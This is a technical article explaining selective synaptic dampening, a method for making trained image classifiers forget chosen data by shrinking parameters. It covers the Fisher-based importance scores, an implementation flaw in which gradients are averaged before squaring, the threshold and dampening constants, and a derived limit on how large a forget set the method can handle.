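# Selective Synaptic Dampening: Making a Trained Network Forget Chosen Data by Shrinking Parameters

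## Machine unlearning and where selective synaptic dampening comes from

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) is a method for making a trained neural network forget chosen training examples without retraining it. It belongs to machine unlearning, a branch of machine learning that aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the method for image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into classes such as "rocket" or "mushroom".

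A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on some set of examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. Training takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each batch shifts nearly all the parameters, and every later shift depends on the earlier ones, so no example's contribution ends up in one place where it could be deleted like a row in a database.

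### Why anyone would want a model to forget

Much of the early work had a legal motive. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but a company may have already trained a model on it. Deleting the stored copy is then not enough, because, as Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) point out in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, attacks can recover information about training data from the finished model. For example, an attacker who can establish that a person's record was used to train a network that predicts bankruptcy risk may learn that person's bankruptcy history. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, describe a company that must remove one user's photographs from a trained face recognition system.

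Other reasons for unlearning have little to do with privacy. Some of the training labels may be wrong. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) studies this case, using a filter to choose suspicious examples for the model to forget. Someone may also have planted examples to make the model misbehave. Or a developer may want to remove an ability, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, though it can be hard even to list the training examples responsible.

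In all these cases the obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one without the offending data, but this can take a lot of computation. In the experiments of Foster and colleagues, retraining took only between about five minutes and a little over half an hour on one graphics card, because the networks and images were small. The argument for unlearning rests on larger models and on repeated deletion requests, each of which would require another full training run. Retraining also obliges the owner to keep the whole training set for as long as the model is in use.

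### What counts as having forgotten

Let $D$ be the full training set. The forget set $D_f$ is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D_r$ is everything else. A training procedure $A$ produces the original parameters $\theta_o = A(D)$. Running $A$ from scratch on the retain set alone gives the retrained model $\theta_r = A(D_r)$. An unlearning algorithm starts from $\theta_o$ and produces new parameters $\theta_u$. *Forget or Fine-tune?* defines the goal as making the outputs of $\theta_u$ follow the same distribution as those of $\theta_r$, using much less computation than retraining.

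The comparison is between outputs because comparing parameters directly tells us little. Many different parameter settings give the same performance, and the same data can produce different networks because the training seed determines the random starting values and the order of the examples. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) deals with this by comparing distributions over many possible training runs. It counts a network as having forgotten when nothing an attacker computes from its parameters could reveal whether the forget set had been in the training data. The paper points out that a network with all its parameters set to a constant passes this test perfectly, so the definition is only interesting if the network must also still work on the retain set.

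The retrained model is a good reference only if the forget set is complete, and with planted or corrupted data it often isn't. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* covers the case where the developer has found only a small part of the bad data. A model retrained on the remaining data would then learn the undetected corruption again.

### The models and pictures that recur

Most work on SSD uses two networks, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. ResNet18 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and has about 11 million parameters. The Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The version Foster and colleagues used has about 85 million parameters.

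The pictures come mainly from the CIFAR collections of small colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 has ten classes. CIFAR-100 has 100, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Krizhevsky writes on the collections' home page that each CIFAR-100 image also has a coarser label, one of 20 superclasses. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with only the coarse labels. A network trained on it learns, for example, to label pictures from five of the original classes (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) as "people".

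This nesting lets researchers set different forgetting tasks. In full-class forgetting, the forget set contains every example with one label. In subclass forgetting, it contains one part of a superclass, such as the rockets among the vehicles, while similar pictures with the same label stay in the retain set. In random forgetting, it contains individual images chosen at random, 100 from CIFAR-10 in the original SSD experiments. A single person's deletion request can resemble any of these tasks. In a face recognition network the person is a class, but for most other models the request covers a few records among many similar ones.

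### The three usual measurements

Forget accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the forgotten kind of data, and retain accuracy is the share on the rest. Researchers can measure either on training examples or on held-out test examples, and the results can differ considerably. Golatkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified all of its training images correctly but got 14.4% of the test images wrong. Foster and colleagues do not specify which images they scored.

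The third measurement is a membership inference attack, a test that uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. This is possible because networks usually perform better, and give higher probabilities to their answers, on examples they trained on. Foster and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate outputs on training data from those on test data. The score is the percentage of the forget set that it classifies as training data. For the rocket class in CIFAR-100, the original ResNet18 scored 93% and a retrained one scored 1%.

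The membership inference attack is much less reliable when the images to forget are chosen at random. In that test, the attack score was about 76% for the original ResNet18 and about 74% for the retrained model, even though the retrained model had never trained on those images. A network that recognises a new image easily gives much the same output as one that trained on it, so the attack cannot tell the two apart. A raw attack score therefore means very little without the retrained model's score for comparison.

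Tran and Woo argue more generally in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) that current metrics measure only a model's predictions. Forget accuracy has this problem. One of Golatkar and colleagues' baselines removed the forgotten class from the network's final layer, which reduced forget accuracy to zero but left every earlier layer unchanged.

### Why zero is the wrong target

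The unlearning method with the lowest forget accuracy is not necessarily the best. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, by Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, illustrates this with a network that has learned the class "aeroplanes" from pictures of many aircraft, including Boeings. Suppose the owner wants to remove the Boeings. A network that had never trained on a Boeing would still call most of them aeroplanes, because they look like the other aeroplanes. Foster and colleagues retell the example with a network that classifies a Boeing as a mushroom. Forgetting Boeings would not explain this error in a network that can still classify other aircraft. The network has learned a new wrong label for Boeings, which requires it to recognise them, and an outsider who notices the pattern can infer what somebody tried to remove.

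Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Over-forgetting is the broader term for changing a model more than retraining without the forget set would, so that it is abnormally wrong on the forget set or performs worse on other data.

The right forget accuracy depends on what else is in the data, as the retrained models in these studies show. When Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 training images of one CIFAR-10 class and retrained, the new network still classified about 81% of those images correctly. When they removed the whole class, it got none right because it could no longer predict that class. Results for subclasses vary widely. A ResNet18 that Foster and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-20 without the sea pictures still put 91% of them in the right superclass, where the other natural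 scenes had stayed, but when the rockets were removed instead, the figure was 11%. Finding the right forget accuracy therefore requires a retrained model or some substitute for one. Foster and colleagues define good unlearning as matching the retrained model's attack score, but concede that the field has not agreed on what a good score is.

### From pruning to forgetting

SSD relies on scoring each parameter by how much it matters, an idea much older than unlearning. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used such scores to make networks smaller. They estimated how much the loss would rise if they deleted a given parameter, using the second derivative of the loss (how sharply the loss curves as the parameter moves), and deleted the parameters with the lowest scores. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, this did far less damage than deleting the parameters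 smallest in magnitude. They also briefly mentioned the option of shrinking the low-scoring parameters instead of setting them to zero.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016; journal version 2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used importance scores to protect what a network had already learned. A network that learns a second task tends to lose the first, because training overwrites the parameters that the first task needed. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss that pulls each parameter back towards its old value, more strongly if the parameter mattered more to the old task. They set the strength of the pull using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the second derivative of the loss and needs only gradients to compute.

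Golatkar and colleagues then turned the same scores to deliberate forgetting, and noted the kinship with both earlier methods. Their Fisher forgetting adds random noise to every parameter:

$$w_i' = w_i + s\,F_i^{-1/4}\,n_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the parameter, $F_i$ is its importance on the retain set, $n_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and $s$ sets the overall amount of noise. A parameter with one ten-thousandth of another's importance gets ten times the noise. The parameters that the retain set depends on stay roughly where they were, while the noise overwhelms the others and whatever information they held about the forget set.

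This formula does not use the forget set. It adds noise to every parameter, with more going to those that matter less to the retain set, whether or not they have anything to do with the data to be forgotten. In the method's original test of forgetting a CIFAR-10 class, the error on the retain set rose from zero to 2.6%, a tolerable increase. When Foster and colleagues ran the method on ResNet18, it did far more damage and took longer than retraining from scratch.

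Foster and colleagues' own method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), keeps the importance scores but drops the noise. SSD scores every parameter twice, once on the forget set and once on the full training set. It leaves alone any parameter whose forget-set score is not well above its full-set score. It multiplies each of the others by a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller the more the forget-set score exceeds the full-set score. No further training follows. The method assumes that a large network stores some of what it memorises about particular examples in parameters that little else depends on. Shrinking those parameters should remove the network's ability to recognise a person as Jane Smith, for example, but preserve its general ability to recognise that a picture contains a person. The model's owner can compute the full-set scores once, store them and discard the training data.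 Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the method provides no mathematical guarantee that the forgetting has worked.

The main rivals at the time all forgot by training further:

- Bad Teacher, from Chundawat and colleagues, trains the network to copy a randomly initialised network on the forget set and its own original outputs on retained examples.
- UNSIR, from Tarun and colleagues, generates noise images that maximise the loss for the unwanted class, trains briefly on these mixed with retained data, and then repairs the damage with a round on retained data alone.
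- Random relabelling, from Graves and colleagues, gives the forget examples randomly chosen wrong labels and continues training. (Foster and colleagues call this "amnesiac", a name that Graves and colleagues gave to a different method, which undoes stored training steps.)

All three need retained data at the moment of each request. Bad Teacher and random relabelling also push the network towards random answers on the forget set, which can easily make it overshoot. On a medical dataset of epileptic seizures, Chundawat and colleagues found that a retrained model classified 70% of 50 forgotten samples correctly, compared with 30% after random relabelling and 74% after Bad Teacher. But when they removed the rockets from CIFAR-20, Bad Teacher's membership attack score on ResNet18 was 0.00, against 0.52 for the retrained model, a gap they interpreted as success. *RULER* (2026) tested an adapted,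 single-teacher version of Bad Teacher on networks for tabular data. This version passed the checks on outputs, but with 1% of the records to forget, it pushed those records further from the retained ones inside the network than any of the four other approximate methods compared.

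## Scoring how much each parameter matters to a set of examples

Foster and colleagues build their importance score on the same idea as Le Cun and colleagues' pruning scores, which is to estimate how much the loss rises when one parameter moves. If parameter $\theta_i$ moves by a small amount $\delta$ and the others stay where they are, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g_i\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_i\,\delta^2$$

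Here $g_i$ is the gradient and $h_i$ is the second derivative, or curvature. At a minimum of the loss, $g_i$ is zero, since otherwise a small step in one direction would lower the loss. That leaves only the curvature term. If $h_i$ is 2, moving the parameter by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. If $h_i$ is 0.02, the same move raises it by 0.0001, so the parameter matters a hundred times less.

When pruning deletes a parameter, it changes that parameter by its whole value, so the estimated increase in loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h_i\theta_i^2$. SSD leaves out the $\theta_i^2$, so its score measures how sensitive the loss is to a parameter. A parameter very close to zero can therefore score highly even though shrinking it would change almost nothing.

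### From curvature to squared gradients

Second derivatives are expensive to compute for millions of parameters. SSD avoids them by using the Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. A classifier gives each possible label $y$ a probability $p$, and the usual loss (cross-entropy) is $-\log p$ for the correct label. Differentiating this twice gives

$$-\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial \theta_i^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

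We average both sides over all the labels, weighting each label by the probability $p$ that the model gives it. In the last term, the weight cancels the $1/p$, leaving the sum of the second derivatives of the probabilities. This sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the parameters are. So the average second derivative of the loss equals the average squared first derivative when labels are drawn from the model. This average is the Fisher information. Computing it for every pair of parameters gives the Fisher information matrix, whose diagonal holds one number per parameter.

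In practice most code makes one more substitution and uses the label in the training data instead of labels drawn from the model. The score of parameter $i$ on a dataset $D$ is then the mean squared gradient:

$$F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on one example. A parameter's score on the forget set divided by its score on the full training set is its importance ratio.

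### A calculation by hand

Take a single weight in the network's last layer, the one that connects some feature of the picture to the network's score for "rocket". Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, work out the gradient for such a weight. It is $(p-y)h$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to "rocket", $y$ is 1 for a rocket and 0 for anything else, and $h$ is the strength of the feature in that picture. For three invented pictures:

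| Picture | $y$ | $p$ | $h$ | Gradient | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rocket | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Blurry rocket | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.21, so the score is 0.07. The blurry rocket accounts for three quarters of the score because the network is least sure of that picture.

If the labels were drawn from the model instead, each picture would contribute $p(1-p)h^2$, which for a last-layer weight is exactly the second derivative. The contributions would be 0.36, 0.24 and 0.09, and the score would be 0.23. The clear rocket would count most, because the feature is strongest there. Using training labels as a shortcut therefore changes both the size of the score and which pictures contribute most to it.

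### What the score assumes

Keeping only the diagonal ignores interactions between parameters, but there is little choice, since the full matrix for an 11-million-parameter ResNet18 would have about 120 trillion entries. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) note in *Fishers for Free?* that the diagonal reflects each parameter's effect on the output if the parameters are treated as independent. Suppose instead that the loss depends on two parameters only through their sum, as in $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2$, and that the sum is currently 1. Raising one by $\delta$ and lowering the other by $\delta$ leaves the loss unchanged, but the diagonal predicts an increase of $\delta^2$. Lowering both by $\delta$ increases the loss by $2\delta^2$, twice the prediction. SSD shrinks many parameters at once without checking their combined effect.

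The curvature argument also needs the model to be at a minimum of the loss. Foster and colleagues assume this, though they stopped training early, before the network had necessarily reached one. Even at a perfect minimum for the full training set, a parameter's gradients on the forget set and the retain set can be nonzero and cancel each other out. In that case, for small changes to the parameter, the gradient affects the loss on the forget set more than the curvature does.

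Another reading of the score avoids this difficulty. Moving a parameter by $\delta$ changes the loss on each example by about $\delta$ times that example's gradient, so $F_i\delta^2$ is the mean squared change in the individual losses. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) derives the penalty in elastic weight consolidation this way, without mentioning curvature. This reading is arguably the better justification for SSD too, because a high score means that the losses on individual examples depend heavily on the parameter, regardless of where training stopped.

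The use of training labels has drawn the most criticism. Machine learning researchers call the resulting matrix the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that it is not an empirical estimate of the Fisher information, because the training labels are not sampled from the model's predictions. The two converge at a minimum, but only if the model can represent the true label distribution and there is enough data relative to the model's size. Large networks usually have too little data for this.

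High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher is close to the real one either. In Kunstner and colleagues' tests with logistic regression, the two matched when the model's assumptions about the data held, at an accuracy of 73%. When the assumptions didn't hold, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong, even though accuracy was at least 85%. An earlier review, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), had already described the empirical version as considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. Drawing one random label per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the real Fisher for the same amount of computation, so saving computation is a poor reason to use the empirical version.

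These critics mainly addressed training algorithms that use the matrix to choose each step's direction and size. SSD only has to find parameters that matter unusually much to the forget set, which may be less demanding. The closest direct evidence is in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025), which compares several ways of computing the scores for elastic weight consolidation. Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. The test split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. Average test accuracy was 69.5% with no protection, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact Fisher. Drawing one label per example gave 83.8%, too close to the empirical result to establish a difference. The empirical Fisher therefore gave most of the exact Fisher's benefit, at least for protecting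 knowledge.

### When the gradients almost vanish

A network that fits its training data very well produces tiny gradients on that data. Suppose further training raises the probability for the clear rocket from 0.9 to 0.999. The picture's gradient shrinks 100-fold, from −0.2 to −0.002, and its contribution to the score shrinks 10,000-fold, from 0.04 to 0.000004. The true second derivative shrinks only about 90-fold, from 0.36 to 0.004. Liu and Chang show the same effect in a trained network. When the network classifies a picture correctly with near certainty, the scores of the last-layer weights are close to zero for every class, including the correct one.

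This can stop a method from working. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) describes a network that predicts how batteries wear out and uses elastic weight consolidation to protect what it has learned. When the researchers computed the scores after training converged, the protective penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the main loss and had no effect, so they computed the scores at the tenth pass through the data instead. Their formula squares the gradients of whole batches, so cancellation within batches, discussed below, may have made the problem worse.

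SSD is partly protected from shrinking gradients because it uses the ratio of the forget-set and full-set scores, which stays the same if every gradient shrinks by the same factor. But networks don't fit all examples equally well. On CIFAR-100, Wiest found that the contributions of individual examples spanned more than three orders of magnitude, even after leaving out the top and bottom 5%. In another test, Wiest trained a small network on 512 points from two classes, with 5% of the labels flipped. The mislabelled points contributed 78% of the total score.

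A parameter's score in SSD depends on how well the network has fitted the forget set, as well as on what the parameter does. Mislabelled examples that the network still gets wrong produce large gradients, so the parameters that affect them score highly. Ordinary, well-fitted images can produce small gradients and therefore low scores. If a parameter's gradient is 0.01 on every image in the forget set, its score there is 0.0001. If one image in a thousand in the full training set has a gradient of 1, the parameter's full-set score is at least 0.001. The importance ratio then cannot exceed 0.1, and SSD will normally leave the parameter alone, even if the network relies on it heavily to recognise the forget set.

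Researchers in continual learning have proposed two fixes. Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the network's class scores while computing importance, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. Wiest divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output, which gives well-fitted and badly fitted examples roughly equal weight. Mislabelled points, which make up 5% of the data, then account for 5.4% of the total score. Accuracy on a benchmark of unusual renderings of everyday objects, such as cartoons and sculptures, rises by 2 percentage points over ordinary elastic weight consolidation. Both fixes are meant to preserve old knowledge, and neither paper tests them on deliberate forgetting. LFSSD, a later version of SSD, removes the loss and the labels from the score.

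### Averaging before squaring

The formula above squares each example's gradient and then takes the mean. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that the code released with SSD instead averages the gradients within each batch, squares that average, and then takes the mean over batches.

The order of squaring and averaging can greatly change the score. Suppose a batch contains two examples, with gradients of +3 and −3 for some parameter. Squaring first gives $(9+9)/2 = 9$. Averaging first gives $0^2 = 0$, so a parameter that strongly affects both examples appears not to matter. If both gradients were +3, both methods would give 9.

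More generally, let the gradients in a dataset have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For random batches of size $B$, the expected scores are approximately

$$\text{squaring first: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{averaging first: } \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

Kunstner and colleagues split the empirical Fisher into the same two parts, a variance and a squared mean. Averaging the gradients over a batch before squaring them leaves the squared mean unchanged but divides the variance by the batch size. With batches of 64, the size Lanyon and colleagues used, this removes about 98% of the variance.

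On the full training set, the mean gradient is close to zero if training has come near a minimum. Almost the whole score is then variance, so averaging the gradients first makes the score nearly 64 times smaller. Within a single class, the gradients are often similar, so their mean is far from zero and averaging first reduces the score much less.

The rocket weight shows why they agree. In a ResNet18 the features entering the last layer are never negative, so the gradient $(p-y)h$ is negative or zero for every rocket and positive or zero for every other picture. Gradients from rockets therefore can't cancel one another, but they can cancel with gradients from other pictures in a mixed batch. With the three invented pictures, squaring first gives a score of 0.10 for the two rockets and 0.07 for all three pictures, a ratio of 1.4. Averaging first gives 0.09 and 0.028, a ratio of 3.2.

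With full-sized batches the inflation can be much larger:

| | Squaring first | Averaging first, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set (mean 0, variance 1) | 1 | 0.016 |
| Forget class (mean 1, variance 1) | 2 | 1.016 |
| Importance ratio | 2 | 65 |

SSD changes a parameter when its importance ratio exceeds a selection threshold α, which Foster and colleagues set to 10 for ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets. In this example, SSD would leave the parameter unchanged with the first method and shrink it drastically with the second.

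The size of the inflation depends on the forget set. Images chosen at random from the whole dataset have gradients about as mixed as the rest, so in batches of equal size both scores fall by a similar factor and the ratio changes little. The inflation is greatest when the forget set is a single image. Its score doesn't fall at all, because its batch has no other gradients to average with. For every parameter with a near-zero mean gradient, the full-set score still falls nearly 64-fold, which makes the ratio about 64 times too high.

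### Why the shortcut is common

Van de Ven traces the practice to PyTorch, the software library used for much of this research. Its ordinary batch operations return only the combined gradient of a batch, so getting individual gradients requires processing examples one at a time. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the same shortcut, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common way to compute the Fisher in that field.

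Li and colleagues explain that a similar shortcut, squaring a batch's summed gradient and rescaling the result, gives an unbiased estimate of the real Fisher if the labels are sampled from the model. Each example's expected gradient is then zero, so the products of different examples' gradients average out to zero. With training labels, the expected gradients may not be zero, so these products may not average out.

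In elastic weight consolidation, the shortcut has little effect on accuracy. Van de Ven's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 83.4% with batches of 128 and 83.3% with individual gradients, although the best penalty strengths differed. On an easier test with handwritten digits, the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact Fisher did. Li and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, where squaring the summed gradients gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the usual score. When they instead used the optimiser's running average of squared batch gradients from training, accuracy was 75.3% with rescaling and 61.5% without.

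This reassurance doesn't apply to SSD, because SSD compares scores from two datasets. Elastic weight consolidation multiplies all its scores by one adjustable number, so tuning that number compensates for most of the change in scale. In SSD, raising α can offset an inflation that is the same for every parameter, but the inflation varies with how closely the forget set's gradients agree for each parameter.

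### The corrected version

Averaging first also makes the score depend on how the examples are batched. For gradients of +3, +3, −3 and −3 in batches of two, the score is 9 if the gradients in each batch have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. Foster and colleagues described SSD as deterministic and so reported no spread for most of its results. But with their released code, shuffling the same data differently can produce a different unlearned network from the same starting model.

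Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code to square each example's gradient before averaging. They ran it on each trained network with ten different shuffles, and the shuffle never changed the accuracies.

The corrected version is much slower than the original code, taking about 373 seconds on average to unlearn a whole class from a ResNet18, compared with 12. According to the paper, its unlearning times include 180 seconds for measuring the results, which cannot be true of the 12-second figure, so the exact ratio is doubtful. Still, 373 seconds is roughly a third of the time it took to train the network, which weakens the case for SSD as a quick alternative to retraining.

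Some of that computation is avoidable. Foster and colleagues found that reusing stored full-set scores saved 84% of SSD's own running time with the original code. Scoring only a sample of the examples could also save time. In van de Ven's CIFAR-10 test, computing the exact Fisher on 500 random examples per task gave 84.6% accuracy, compared with 84.9% using all of them, and the whole run took no longer than with the batch shortcut. Specialised software can also extract individual gradients from a batch, although Li and colleagues note that one such library, BackPACK, doesn't support layer normalisation, a standard component of the Vision Transformer.

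Lanyon and colleagues kept α at 10, a value Foster and colleagues had chosen using the inflated ratios, and left retuning to future work. When the forget set is a whole class, the corrected ratios should be lower for many parameters, so the same threshold selects fewer of them and the edit is weaker. Comparing the two versions at the same α therefore partly compares two edit strengths. The weaker edit may be why forget accuracy varied far more between trained models with the corrected version.

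Van de Ven warns against copying the best settings from another paper unless the implementation matches, and SSD's threshold is a good example of why. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses its own version of SSD to remove single records. It squares each record's gradient separately, as the formula requires, and sets the threshold to 10. With the same threshold and batches of 64, the original code would apply a much looser test to a single record, because 10 on its inflated ratio corresponds to a true ratio of only about 0.16.

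## Selecting parameters and shrinking them

SSD selects which parameters to change by comparing each parameter's score on the forget set, $F_i(D_f)$, with its score on other data. Foster and colleagues build the editing rule in three steps, starting with a crude form of pruning that would wreck the network and then fixing its faults.

### From deleting to dampening

The crudest rule sets a parameter to zero if it has any importance at all on the forget set:

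$$\theta_i \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{if } F_i(D_f) > 0$$

This rule would remove what the network learned from the forget set, along with almost everything else it learned. A parameter scores zero only if its gradient is zero on every image in the forget set. For a last-layer weight, whose gradient is $(p-y)h$, this normally requires the feature $h$ to be zero on all those images, because the network's probabilities come close to 0 and 1 without reaching them. Most parameters therefore score above zero, and the rule deletes them all, including those needed to classify the retain set.

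The next step is to delete a parameter only if it matters much more to the forget set than to the retain set:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{if } F_i(D_f) > \alpha F_i(D_r)$$

This rule protects knowledge that the two sets share. If a parameter matters a lot for recognising rockets but nearly as much for buses and trains, the rule leaves it unchanged. Because the rule depends only on the ratio, it can also delete parameters that hardly matter to any image, but this does little harm.

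The remaining fault is that the rule is all-or-nothing. With α = 10, a parameter with a ratio of 10.1 gets the same treatment as one with a ratio of 1,000. Foster and colleagues argue that this forces a bad choice, because a low α deletes too many borderline parameters and a high α spares too many specialised ones. Their final rule shrinks the selected parameters instead:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \beta_i\,\theta_i \quad \text{if } F_i(D_f) > \alpha F_i(D), \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\, 1\right)$$

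Here $\beta_i$ is the dampening factor and λ is the dampening constant. With λ = 1, the factor is one divided by the importance ratio, so more specialised parameters shrink more. A larger λ shrinks every selected parameter less, and the upper limit of 1 stops a very large λ from making parameters grow. The rule also uses the full-set score in place of the retain-set score, for practical reasons discussed below.

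The table shows five invented weights, with α = 10 and λ = 1, the settings for ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets. For simplicity, it uses the same ratio for all three rules.

| Importance ratio | Original weight | Delete if important at all | Delete if ratio above 10 | Dampening factor | Shrink if ratio above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| 8 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | none | −0.4 |
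| 12 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| 15 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | −0.02 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The paper's pseudocode doesn't quite match this rule. The equation takes the minimum of the factor and 1, but the pseudocode takes the minimum of the shrunken weight and the original. The result is the same for positive weights. For the weight of −0.3, however, the minimum of −0.02 and −0.3 is −0.3, so the weight doesn't change. Read literally, the pseudocode never shrinks a negative weight. If λ were larger than the importance ratio, the pseudocode would push negative weights further from zero, which the upper limit was meant to prevent.

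*Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) prints the same line in its pseudocode for ASSD, a version of SSD that sets its own threshold. The line is probably a slip in the write-up. Lanyon and colleagues reworked the released code and reported a fault in its importance scores, but none in its dampening step. New implementations should follow the equation, as *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* does by limiting the factor to 1 before multiplying.

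### How close dampening is to pruning

The selection rule and the dampening rule together imply a limit that Foster and colleagues do not state. SSD changes a parameter only if its importance ratio is above α, and then multiplies it by λ divided by that ratio. As long as λ is no larger than α, every changed parameter therefore has

$$\beta_i < \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

With α = 10 and λ = 1, every selected parameter loses more than 90% of its value. For face recognition, Foster and colleagues used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, so each selected parameter loses more than 99.8%. At these settings the edit is close to pruning, and which parameters are changed matters much more than how far they are shrunk.

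The abrupt jump at the threshold also remains. A parameter with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 keeps less than a tenth. The shrinking would begin gradually only if λ equaled α. With both at 10, the three factors in the table would be 0.83, 0.67 and 0.2, so the parameters would shrink much less. Foster and colleagues searched for λ only between 0.1 and 5, and for α between 0.1 and 100, so their search mostly covered settings with a large jump.

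An experiment by Schoepf and colleagues supports the view that λ matters little. They searched over values of α and λ while making a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 forget the rocket class. α strongly affected the results, but λ had no notable effect on accuracy or the membership attack score, except that accuracy dropped significantly at λ = 0, which sets the selected parameters to zero (pure pruning). They take the drop as evidence for shrinking parameters rather than zeroing them, because a zeroed parameter can act like a dead neuron, which no longer responds to any input.

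That explanation is doubtful. A network's output changes continuously with its parameters, so keeping a thousandth of a weight should have almost the same effect as deleting it. The search also varied α, and a low α in the runs with λ = 0 could have caused the drop. A fair test would compare shrinking with deleting on the same set of parameters.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) use a different version of the formula in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*. They divide each selected parameter by $1 + \lambda r_i$, where $r_i$ is its importance ratio. With λ = 1 this makes little difference, since a ratio of 50 gives a factor of 1/51 instead of 1/50. But raising λ shrinks parameters more in their formula and less in the original.

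### A limit on how much SSD can forget at once

Another limit, also a derivation and not a result from the original paper, follows from the fact that the full training set includes the forget set. Suppose the forget set makes up a fraction $f$ of the data, and the scores are averages of per-example squared gradients. Then

$$F_i(D) = f\,F_i(D_f) + (1-f)\,F_i(D_r) \;\ge\; f\,F_i(D_f)$$

and dividing gives

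$$\frac{F_i(D_f)}{F_i(D)} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

The ratio reaches $1/f$ only if the parameter has no importance for the retain set. If the forget set is 10% of the training data, as a single CIFAR-10 class is, no ratio can exceed 10, so SSD with α = 10 changes nothing. Foster and colleagues did not encounter this problem because their largest forget sets were CIFAR-20 classes, which are 5% of the data. They list forgetting larger subsets as an open question and note that experiments typically remove no more than 5–10% of the data.

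The two limits together confine the dampening factor to a range between $\lambda f$ and $\lambda/\alpha$. For some of the original experiments, the ranges would be:

| Task | Share of data to forget | α | λ | Ratios SSD can select | Possible dampening factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 class, ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 1 | 10 to 20 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 class, ResNet18 | 1% | 10 | 1 | 10 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
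| CIFAR-100 class, Vision Transformer | 1% | 5 | 1 | 5 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images, ResNet18 | 0.2% | 10 | 1 | 10 to 500 | 0.002 to 0.1 |

When SSD removes a CIFAR-20 class from a ResNet18, a parameter just over the threshold keeps 10% of its value, and the most specialised parameter possible keeps 5%. The amount of shrinking can therefore vary only slightly with a parameter's importance.

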